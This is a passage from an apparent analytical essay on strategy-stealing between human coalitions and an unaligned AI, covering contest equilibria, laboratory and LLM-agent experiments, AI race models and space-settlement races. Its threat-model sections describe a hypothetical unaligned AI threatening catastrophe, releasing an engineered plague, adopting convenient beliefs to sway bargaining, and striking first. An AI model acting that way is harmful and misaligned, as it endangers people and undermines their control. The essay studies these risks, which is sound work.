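| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.125 | 0.875 | 50% |
| 1 (Dai's game) | 67% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The final shares are the same in the first row and the last, so they don't show that the players in the last row waste as much as the whole prize is worth. Researchers face this problem in practice too. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in wars, lobbying and patent races it can be impossible to collect data on effort, so only the outcome is observable.

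The formula holds only up to $r = 2$ because, beyond that point, each player would spend more than half the prize's value for a half chance of winning it, and would rather drop out. In the extreme case of an all-pay auction, bidders have to randomize their bids. *Search Contests* (2026) cites a proof that if the bidders are identical, their total spending still equals the value of the prize on average.

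Waste also rises with the number of players. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the general formula for $r$ up to 1, in which $n$ equal players waste a fraction $r(n-1)/n$ of the prize. In Dai's version, with $r = 1$, two players waste half of it, four waste three quarters and a hundred waste 99%. Each player spends less as more join, but their combined spending rises.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

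This is a problem for the argument from 99 groups, which relies on having many competitors. We can apply Dai's payoff to Christiano's numbers to see how much the competitors would waste. In this example, which neither of them gives, 100 groups each own 0.01 of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy worth 1. One group is an unaligned AI, and the other 99 make up the human coalition.

Suppose first that all 100 groups compete separately, as they do in the copying proof. If their combined effort is $X$ and one group's effort is $x$, a little more effort wins that group more of the prize at the rate $(X-x)/X^2$. In equilibrium this rate is 1, and since the groups are identical, $X = 100x$:

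$$\frac{99x}{(100x)^2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{99}{10{,}000} = 0.0099$$

Each group uses up 99% of what it owns, wins a hundredth of the second galaxy, and ends with $0.01 - 0.0099 + 0.01 = 0.0101$ galaxies. The coalition has $99 \times 0.0101 = 0.9999$ galaxies. If the 99 groups had let the AI take the entire second galaxy, they would have had 0.99.

Now suppose that the coalition acts as one player and maximizes its own final wealth. The AI burns all of its 0.01 and would burn more if it had more, because at this point each extra unit would win it about nine. The coalition's best reply is the one from the two-player game:

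$$a = \sqrt{0.01} - 0.01 = 0.09$$

It wins $0.09/(0.09+0.01)$, or 90% of the prize, and ends with $0.99 - 0.09 + 0.90 = 1.80$. The AI ends with $0.01 - 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.10$.

Finally, suppose the coalition and the AI agree to divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they already own instead of competing for it. The coalition then has $0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98$ and the AI has 0.02.

| | Burned by the coalition | Burned by the AI | Coalition's part of the prize | Coalition's final wealth | AI's final wealth | Coalition's share of all wealth |
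|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate competitors | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Coalition acts as one | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 1.80 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Proportional peace | 0 | 0 | 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 99% |

The coalition keeps its share in the first row and nearly doubles its wealth in the second. When the groups compete separately, each extra unit a group burns wins it one more unit of the prize, but 98/99 of that unit comes from other coalition members, so the coalition takes only about 0.01 from the AI for every unit it burns.

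The united coalition could still win 99% of the prize by copying the AI exactly, with every group burning its whole 0.01. It would win another 0.09 of a galaxy but burn another 0.90, ending with 0.99 instead of 1.80. In this game, protecting its share leaves the coalition with 0.81 of a galaxy less than maximizing its wealth would.

The obvious objection, as with the lone farm, is that the loss of share could grow over time. The AI has multiplied its wealth by ten in one contest, while the coalition hasn't even doubled its own. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this pattern the paradox of power: the poorer side puts more of what it has into fighting, and so improves its relative position. Suppose the two sides go on to compete for a third galaxy, a fourth, and so on, playing each contest as if it were the last. By the third contest, the AI can afford to burn 0.25, the same as the coalition,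 and from then on it wins half of every prize. After ten contests, the results are:

| | Coalition's wealth | AI's wealth | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate competitors | 1.09 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Coalition acts as one | 4.27 | 2.32 | 65% |
| Proportional peace | 10.89 | 0.11 | 99% |

The objection is correct that the share would eventually fall to about half. But the coalition that let this happen is still almost four times as rich as the one that kept its 99%.

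Share has some value as a means, so a coalition that looked ahead would defend it more. If the coalition burned 0.19 in the first contest instead of 0.09, it would end that contest with 1.75 instead of 1.80, but the AI would have only 0.05 to spend in the next one. After the second contest, the coalition would have 2.35, compared with 2.27 if it had considered only one contest at a time. It would also have reason to defend its share if it expected a war that the larger side would win outright. Both reasons justify burning somewhat more than 0.09, but nowhere near the 0.98 that separate competitors burn.

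A more serious difficulty is that the 99 groups have to act as one. When the coalition burns only 0.09, a member could win almost ten more for itself by secretly burning one more unit. The result in the second row of the table therefore depends on the members having an agreement and some way to enforce restraint and divide the winnings.

### What people spend in the laboratory

In experiments, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. In the first laboratory test of a Tullock contest, in 1989, pairs of participants competed for $8. In equilibrium each would have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews this and 29 other studies of lottery contests between equal players. Twenty-eight of the 30 found significant overspending, at rates from 10% to 256% above equilibrium, with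 a median of 72%. In several of the studies, the average participant lost money.

Overspending grows with the number of players. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy in which players spent 30% more than the equilibrium amount in groups of two, 61% more in groups of four and 230% more in groups of nine. Since equilibrium waste also rises with group size, the two effects multiply:

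| Players | Equilibrium waste, as a part of the prize | Overspending | Actual waste, as a part of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

At these rates, nine people competing for a $10 prize would spend about $29 in total. Chowdhury and Marini (2023) re-analyzed the same 30 studies in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment that takes its title from the review. They found that each additional player adds about 20 percentage points to the overspending rate. People who played only once also overspent by about 45 points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that some of the excess comes from inexperience. Chowdhury and Marini warn that the data come from only five Western countries and that they couldn't weight the studies by size or precision.

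Some of the overspending is error. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and each should have spent 22.5. Players with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Both budgets were large enough to allow the right amount, but the larger one left more room for mistakes. People who earned their budget also spent less than people who were given it.

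Other participants seem to want something besides money. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid for a chance to win it. In Mago and colleagues' experiment, 67% behaved as though they cared about out-earning their rivals. This motive can increase waste, since players in Dai's game burn twice as much if they care about their share of the total instead of their wealth.

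These games are played for a few dollars, and the experimenter chooses the payoff formula, so we can learn from them how people behave under that formula but not whether states or AI developers face it. The overspending rates may also be a poor guide to what aligned AI systems would do on people's behalf. A capable system shouldn't make the arithmetic mistakes, so its spending would probably be closer to the equilibrium than to 72% above it. But it might still compete for status if its owner wants that. Dai's version of the contest should also produce less overspending than most of these experiments did, because his players divide the prize in proportion to effort. Sheremeta reports that people spend closer to the equilibrium amount under this rule than when one player wins everything.

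According to Sheremeta, when two contestants can communicate before they spend, they usually agree to spend close to nothing. In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang tested the effect of communication on two competing groups. Communication between the groups made the competition less destructive, but communication within each group made it more aggressive. A group's strength depended on the effort of its weakest contributor, so members used their conversations to make sure that everyone put in a lot of effort.

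This result differs from the 99-to-1 example, where unity saves the coalition most of its wealth, because the members are fighting different opponents. The 99 groups waste resources mainly on fighting each other, and uniting lets them stop. The members of a laboratory team are already on the same side, so unity makes them better at fighting the other team. A human coalition that organized itself could therefore waste less or more than before, depending on how much its members had been competing among themselves.

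Sheremeta also describes pairs who avoided the contest through side payments or by flipping a coin, often even when nothing obliged them to honor the result. *Revenge or collusion?* lists similar remedies but notes that researchers have rarely studied them in contests between groups.

Repetition can in principle sustain peace without any agreement. Brookins and Jindapon (2024), in *Collusion in Large Contests*, analyzed players who spend nothing as long as everyone else does, and who return to the equilibrium amount forever once anybody cheats. With $n$ players, this works only if the probability of another round is at least

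$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The threshold is 67% for two players and 80% for four. For the 100 groups it would be 99%, because each gets so little from peace and could win the whole prize by cheating once.

Brookins and Jindapon then ran the four-player version with a prize of 120. The probability of another round was 80% in one treatment, just high enough for zero spending to be self-enforcing, and 50% in the other. Participants spent about 11 units less in the 80% treatment, but the fitted spending curve for that treatment starts at about 39 units and falls only to about 24, close to the one-round equilibrium of 22.5. These are early results from 92 people, but in this experiment spending stayed well above zero even when zero spending could have been self-enforcing.

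### Contests with AI players

So far, few experiments have tested how AI systems behave in contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for studies that compare language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. The total is fixed in that game, so the tournament measured who won but couldn't measure waste.

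In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people played 30 rounds of an all-pay auction against another person or against a neural network trained on human bidding. Two bidders competed for 100 points by raising their bids in steps of 5, and both paid what they had bid. Only the bidder who was behind could stop. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so it makes sense to bid more than the prize is worth. In 14% of pairs, the winning bid averaged more than 100.

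Bidding was somewhat lower against the machines than against people. But both players finished with a profit in only 5% of the pairs that included a machine, compared with 15% of human pairs. Two people sometimes settled into a truce, taking turns to win at a low price, which seldom happened with a machine. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the training data, in which both players made a profit in only 28 of 206 human pairs, rather than to machines in general. How much people waste in a contest can also depend on whom they think they are fighting. For the same opponent, telling people that it was or might be human raised the median price by 7 points, and telling them that it might be a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 9.

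In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a simpler conflict game. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended after the first attack. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival, but both did better under mutual peace than under mutual attack. With no communication and no known end date, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. Public messages reduced this share to 42.5%, while a third agent raised it to 81.3%. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. Communication and additional players had effects in the same direction as in the human experiments. However, the agents couldn't choose how much to spend, so the game measures how often peace fails but not how much is lost.

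The closest test of Dai's game is in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026). Agents running on Google's Gemini bid for a resource, received shares in proportion to their bids, and paid what they bid. In the two-player version the resource was worth 2, so the equilibrium was for each agent to bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. Agents instructed to consider only the current round settled at that equilibrium. Others played ten rounds with a hint that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, each would keep the same share and pay much less. Their bids fell close to zero, and their earnings approached the most that two players can get.

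In one of these games, an agent bid 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2. The agent's share of the resource had fallen from a half to a third, but its earnings had risen from 0.50 to 0.57, so it reasoned that it should hold its bid instead of matching its opponent's. The united coalition in the 99-to-1 example likewise accepts a smaller share for a better outcome.

The hint contributed a lot to this result. The instructions also told the agents to establish low bids, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that exploited them. The experiment therefore shows that such agents can carry out a peace plan, but gives less evidence about whether they would think of one. With more than two agents, the plan worked when each could see every other agent's bid. When they could see only the sum of the bids, they behaved erratically and failed to reach the cooperative outcome, even though an agent needs only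 the sum to work out its own payoff.

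## Threats and gambles that can destroy everything

Players in a contest usually use up only part of what they own, but some strategies put everything at risk. These strategies can succeed even if nobody destroys anything, because others will give up a lot to avoid the danger.

### A threat from one percent

Christiano describes a world in which 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the X-agents give in, the total stays at 100 units, but their part of it falls from 99 to 50.

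Christiano writes that the X-agents have no way to copy this strategy. A group of X-agents with 1% of the world's resources could presumably build the same weapon and make the same demand, but almost everything it threatened to destroy would belong to other X-agents, who want the same things it does. Carrying out the threat would destroy 99 units of what the group values and only one unit of what the Y-agents value.

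The X-agents can't turn the threat against the Y-agents either. They would be risking 99 units to win one, and the Y-agents would have no reason to give in. A threat works only if the victim keeps something by giving in, and the Y-agents would be left with nothing whether they handed over their only unit or the world ended.

How much the X-agents should be willing to pay depends on how likely they think the Y-agents are to go through with it. Call this probability $p$, and let $d$ be the number of units demanded. If the X-agents refuse, they keep 99 units with probability $1-p$ and otherwise have nothing, so paying is better on average when

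$$99 - d > 99(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d < 99p$$

An even split costs them 49 units, so they should agree to it only if they think the threat is at least 49.5% likely to be real. But at a probability of 10%, they should still pay up to 9.9 units, which would leave the Y-agents with almost 11% of the world instead of 1%. A threat that is probably a bluff can therefore multiply a small group's share by ten. (This assumes that one payment settles the matter. If paying encourages more threats, the X-agents should pay less.)

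Once the X-agents have refused, the Y-agents gain nothing by destroying the world and lose the unit they have. If that unit is all they care about, they should back down, and the X-agents should expect them to. The threat is more believable if the Y-agents would prefer an empty world to what the X-agents will do with the other 99 units. The Y-agents could also bind themselves in advance, for example by building a device that goes off automatically unless the X-agents meet their demand. Christiano mentions such commitments as another case that cautious agents can't copy, because the commitments help in bargaining but risk sacrificing part of the universe.

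*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple model to argue that a superintelligence that wants resources would stop short of full predation under surprisingly weak conditions. The model draws partly on the idea that a ruler who takes a share of everything people produce loses income by ruining them. An AI in that position would also lose by destroying the world, so its threat to do so would be less credible. The argument is weaker for an AI that has no use for what people produce, or that has already built the automatic device.

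Some threats would harm one side much more than the other. Christiano points out that an AI that only wants paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on, and would lose little by doing so because it doesn't need to breathe or eat. In a comment on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah also used a threat to kill humans as his example of a strategy that people might be unable to match. Christiano adds that the asymmetry could go the other way, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. The strength of a threat therefore depends on what each side needs to survive, which can be very different from its share of resources.

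In the same comments, Dai suggested that an unaligned AI could also gain by choosing convenient beliefs. It could look for a claim that, if true, would make it likely to win a future war, and that an aligned AI can't check with its owner. It would then start treating the claim as probably true. If the aligned AI copied this belief, it would expect to lose the war and might accept a deal that greatly favored its rival. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the suggestion, but repeated that he didn't imagine the aligned AI literally observing and copying its rival. That seems to deal with this version of the trick, but a rival that sincerely expected to win a war would still be harder to bargain with.

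### Dai's button game

In the 2026 exchange, Dai described a game in which the more cautious player loses everything, although nobody takes a risk or wastes anything. At most one of the two players can win, and they value the possible outcomes as follows:

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A would rather win, but thinks that B's victory is much better than ruin. B cares only about its own victory.

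Player A moves first and has three options. It can press a button, which gives it a 60% chance of winning but otherwise makes both players lose. It can surrender, in which case player B wins. Or it can pass, and then B has the same three options with the same odds. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision. At its turn, B expects $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ from pressing, $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ from passing and nothing from surrendering, so it would press. If A passes, it therefore expects $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. If A presses, it expects $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. Surrendering gives A 2 for certain, so A surrenders.

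The outcome is efficient, since any change would make B worse off. But A has no chance of winning, even though it had the button first, so an efficient outcome doesn't guarantee an equal share. Equal shares don't guarantee efficiency either, since two fleets that both fish the lake hard have equal shares but an inefficient outcome.

A is free to copy B. If it acted as though it cared only about winning, it would press the button immediately and have a 60% chance of winning instead of none. But by its own values, it would be giving up 2 to get 1.8, because of the 40% chance of ruin. The 99 farms make the same kind of bad trade when they turn up their pumps to defend half a percentage point of share.

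We can change the players' values to see what B gains from being indifferent to ruin:

| | What happens | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A values its rival's victory (Dai's game) | A surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both value a rival's victory at 2 | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither values its rival's victory | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |

If B valued A's victory at 2, it would get 2.5 on average, compared with 3 in Dai's game. B would therefore like A to believe that B is indifferent to ruin, whether or not it is.

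A surrenders only because it values B's victory at more than 1.8, or 60% of the value of its own. People who think a world run by an unaligned AI would be as bad as extinction don't meet this condition, so they would press in A's position. Dai's game is therefore a better model of a conflict between two groups of people, or between people and an AI whose goals they partly share, than of a conflict with a paperclip maximizer. The Y-agents' threat is more widely useful because it offers the victim half of the world.

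The outcome is free of risk only because A moves first. Suppose B moves first instead. If B passes, A will pass too, since that gives it an even chance of 3 or 2, worth 2.5, while pressing is worth only 1.8. B therefore expects 1.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so it presses. There is now a 40% chance of ruin, and A expects just 1.2. Both players would be better off if A surrendered, which would give A 2 and B 3. But A can't surrender before its turn, and without a binding promise B has no reason to believe A will surrender later, because A would then rather pass.

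One participant in the exchange expected negotiations over space to be particularly easy because of the values the parties were likely to have. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in his game too, and the cautious player is still at a disadvantage. Another participant pointed out that the game illustrates only one or two of Christiano's eleven failures, but it does show that easy negotiation isn't enough to make the strategy-stealing assumption hold.

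### Recklessness and first strikes

B minds ruin no more than it minds losing, but it isn't malicious, since it would prefer winning to ruin. Christiano calls this kind of advantage recklessness. Agents who don't care whether the world survives can use productive but risky strategies that cautious agents can't copy. For example, a company might skip the safety tests on a dangerous technology and start selling it a year early. A competitor could skip the tests too, but only by accepting a risk that it minds more than the first company does.

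Christiano is relatively calm about the danger from careless people because he thinks malicious people are the greater danger, even though there are fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose careless people outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to one, but a malicious person is 10,000 times as likely to cause extinction. Careless people would then account for only about 9% of the danger.

This argument ranks two sources of danger but doesn't show that either is small. If malicious people are very dangerous, the total is at risk whatever careless people do. The argument also omits the influence that reckless agents gain when nothing goes wrong. A group that repeatedly accepts a one in 10,000 chance of ruin for a large advantage might add little to the overall danger and still overtake everyone who refuses to gamble.

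A first strike is harder to copy because opponents eliminated in one attack can't respond with the same attack. An aligned AI could think of the plan independently and strike first, but it would have to know that there is an enemy and where to find it. An unaligned AI hiding among 99 human groups already knows where its targets are.

Even if every group could strike equally well, keeping proportional shares would do little to protect welfare. Suppose that 99 human groups and one unaligned AI each have a weapon that would wipe out all the others and leave their resources intact, and that all are equally quick to use it. The AI has only a 1% chance of being first, so the human coalition keeps an expected 99% of the resources, as Taylor's theorem guarantees, but at least 98 of the 99 human groups are killed.

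A victim that can strike back changes the attacker's incentives. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives payoffs for two nuclear powers that can each retaliate after an attack, though less powerfully than if they had struck first. The payoffs to one side are:

| | The other side refrains | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −5 |
| Strike | −2 | −4 |

A side that expects peace does best by refraining, because retaliation would leave it 2 worse off if it attacked. A side that expects an attack does best by attacking too, because it can destroy some of the weapons that would otherwise hit it. So peace and war are both equilibria. In both, copying the other side is the best reply and keeps the two sides level, at 0 each in peace and −4 each in war. If retaliation were perfectly secure, a side would gain nothing by striking an enemy, even one about to attack,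 and peace would be the only equilibrium.

AI might make retaliation less secure. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani about AI and nuclear deterrence, says some theorists think AI could disable the networks that control an adversary's nuclear weapons, improve missile defenses, or locate all of the weapons so that an attacker could destroy them at once. A country that could do this would no longer have to expect the −2. Developing the same ability a year later would not help a rival that had already been attacked. The first country might not even need to attack, because others would have good reason to give in to its demands.

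### A race in which everyone keeps an equal chance

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* applies similar reasoning to building a dangerous AI. Suppose that whoever builds one has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe for everyone. Otherwise, winning the race is worth $W$ to the winner and costs the loser the same amount. If a catastrophe costs each side $D$, building alone is better than a world in which nobody builds only when

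$$(1-p)W - pD > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk. Below it, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does. Above it, neither side wants to be the only one building, but each still wants to build if the other will. For example, with $W=1$, $D=9$ and a 20% risk, a side expects −2.6 if it stays out while its rival builds and −1.8 if it joins in. Joining is therefore the better response, even though both sides would get 0 if neither built.

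In this model, a second competitor doesn't make the winning AI any more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors can also give up safety to improve their chance of winning. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

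A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets $1-e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as it is for B in Dai's game. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters. If it is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth $se$ to it. But it has a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster for no benefit. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

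$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses full safety.) With two teams and an enmity of 1, the results are:

| $\mu$ | Safety level | Each team's chance of finishing first | Chance of disaster | Each team's chance of finishing first with a working AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
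| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

Each team matches the other's corner-cutting, so neither gets ahead, and each is as likely to finish first in the most dangerous race as in the safest. This kind of race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. With $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Less enmity reduces the danger, and two teams with $\mu = 1$ would both choose full safety if each thought the other's success was half as good as its own.

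Armstrong and his coauthors then considered what happens when the teams know more, and found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

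| $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safer than either. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if $\mu$ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if $\mu$ is 6. When $\mu$ is 6, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

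We can also put Christiano's 99 human groups and one unaligned AI into the race, which the paper doesn't do. Let $\mu$ and the enmity be 1, and suppose that no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all 100 compete separately, each lowers its safety to 0.01, and the chance of disaster is 99%.

Now suppose that the human groups choose their safety level together and count any member's success as their own. The best of 99 human teams will almost always have a capability close to 1. If the coalition's safety level is $s_H$ and the AI's is a lower $s_A$, the AI therefore finishes first with a probability of about $0.01 + s_H - s_A$. Each side maximizes its chance of finishing first with a working system, which gives

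$$s_H = \frac{0.99 + s_A}{2}, \qquad s_A = \frac{0.01 + s_H}{2}$$

and so $s_H$ is about 0.66 and $s_A$ about 0.34.

| | Coalition finishes first | Chance of disaster | Coalition finishes first with a working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate competitors | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Coalition acts as one | 66% | 45% | 44% |
| Everyone chooses full safety | 99% | 0% | 99% |

As in the contest for the second galaxy, the coalition does much better when its members stop competing with each other, even though it gives up a third of its chance of finishing first. But here a much larger loss remains even after they unite. One hostile team out of 100 creates a 45% chance of disaster, partly by cutting corners itself and partly because the coalition cuts corners to keep up.

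The size of this effect depends on two features of the model. First, cutting corners is a complete substitute for skill when $\mu$ is 1, so the AI can use carelessness to make up for being outnumbered. Second, the 99 teams can't pool their skills, so the coalition is never more capable than its best member. A real coalition with 99% of the world's researchers and computers might be far enough ahead to be careful and still stay ahead.

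## The race to settle space

Most of the resources that anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system. *Space races* (Anders Sandberg, 2018) counts about $10^{10}$ stars in our galaxy as possible destinations, and about $10^{22}$ in the part of the universe that travelers could still reach. A war that ruined half of the Earth's economy would hardly change the total resources available, provided the survivors could still leave. For people who care mainly about the very long run, such a war would therefore matter mostly because it might change who gets the stars.

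AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had this in mind when he called the situation "mostly unit-sum" for people with such values in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. If he is right, copying protects both their share and their absolute outcome.

Dai objected that settling space looks more like overfishing a lake, because settlers may burn a large part of the resources they are competing for to reach them first. Greenblatt replied that they would probably burn only a small fraction even if they never negotiated, because a party can send a huge number of probes at nearly maximum speed without using much of its resources. He added that he hadn't looked into this seriously and might be totally wrong.

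### Hanson's frontier

Dai's worry comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). In Hanson's model, space is empty except for scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each goes to whoever lands first.

Suppose a colony has built up resources $R$ by the time it launches. Each seed costs $C$, and the colony must launch $A$ seeds for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, where nearly every oasis is still free, the colony's expected number of successful offspring is

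$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

If a colony stays for $s$ years and its seeds then travel a distance $x$ at speed $v$, the time between generations is $T = s + x/v$. The frontier therefore advances at an average speed of $x/T$.

If $G$ is greater than 1, a colony can launch a little sooner with fewer seeds and still have descendants, who then pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until $G = 1$, when on average only one seed from each frontier colony survives to found another. At that point, colonies can't cut their stay any further without dying out.

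As an invented example, suppose that oases are 50 light years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and 99 out of 100 die on the way. A new colony has enough resources to launch one seed, and its resources double every 10 years. After 66 years it can launch 100 seeds, one of which should arrive a century later. A colony that waits another 10 years can launch 200 and expect two survivors. But if its descendants do the same, after 100 generations they will be 1,000 years behind the frontier. The colonists who stay at the frontier use all their resources on each launch and lose 99% of them in flight.

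They would also spend a lot of resources on better seeds. In Hanson's simplest case, a colony that needs a trillion ordinary seeds to get one survivor would need only a million if each seed were twice as good at getting through dust, so it would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

In the model, selection changes what colonists want as well as what they spend. Those who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilizations. Parties who wanted to use space for other purposes could therefore lose relative share as well as the resources that everyone uses up in the race.

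However, Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists burn. $R$ is only what a colony can build up during a short stay, which may be a tiny part of a star's mass. He compares colonization to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He uses the model to explain why a region that colonists had already passed through might still look unused, as the stars around us do. A slower wave could follow and use what the first had left. If it started from the same place and traveled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume that the first wave did.

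Another participant in the 2026 exchange, who had spent some time on the question, noted that Hanson's model is compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. This participant once thought that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would probably waste most of its resources, but now put the chance at about 30%.

### How many generations there would be

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations, independent colonies, and values that vary or can change. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg described a way to settle the universe in very few generations. A civilization would use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe would then settle the stars around it. According to the essay *Relativistic Colonization*, their estimates of how long launching all the probes would take ranged from six hours to 11,000 years, and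 the fastest probes would travel at 99% of the speed of light.

With so few generations, selection has few chances to favor faster lineages. In the invented example above, a lineage that waits an extra 10 years per generation is only 20 years behind after two. Sandberg makes the same contrast with Hanson, but notes that the 2013 plan wasn't optimized for speed, so competitors might behave differently.

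*Relativistic Colonization* argues that a probe that gathered matter and copied itself in flight could arrive all across a galaxy at once. Even if it left 10,000 years after an ordinary probe of the same speed, it could claim most of a galaxy 100,000 light years across while the ordinary probe was still spreading out from a single star. But the self-copying probes would have to bring everything they picked up to their own speed by throwing other matter backward. The essay concludes that they would burn a large proportion of all reachable resources, perhaps most, as rocket fuel.

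The essay doesn't calculate this proportion, and a commenter doubted that the probes would be competitive. Speeding up the collected matter takes a huge amount of energy, and stopping to collect it takes time. A probe at 0.999c (99.9% of the speed of light) loses to one at 0.99c if its route is more than about 0.9% longer. The essay's author replied that probes could stop rarely and would compete to make as few stops as possible.

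Carl Shulman gave a different reply to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two neighboring civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill space with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost exactly as fast by doing what the Locusts do until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then starting to use resources for welfare.

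Their probes would need to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that this might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. That lag would hardly matter if the two civilizations started 10 light years apart. It would decide the race only over distances far greater than anyone can travel in an expanding universe. He also expected little drift in values, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

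Hanson agreed that this could work if the Eudaimonians were patient enough to first compete as aggressively as everyone else, which he said would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

Shulman's plan is pure strategy-stealing, and it mainly protects the Eudaimonians' share. He accepted that they would burn resources too, wherever this made them noticeably faster. They would stop once there was nothing left to claim, so the last places settled would survive intact. The amount they burned before then would depend on how much speed they could gain by it.

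### What extra speed costs

The kinetic energy of a probe with mass $m$ is

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

A probe that has to stop also needs fuel for braking, and someone has to accelerate that fuel at the start. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that settlers or invaders can't count on finding equipment at their destination to slow them down. Sandberg gives the fuel requirement for a perfect rocket, which turns all of its fuel into light. Combining it with the launch energy gives a simple formula for the mass that a civilization uses up for each kilogram it delivers:

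$$\frac{1}{1 - v/c}$$

For a trip of a million light years, ignoring the expansion of space, the results are:

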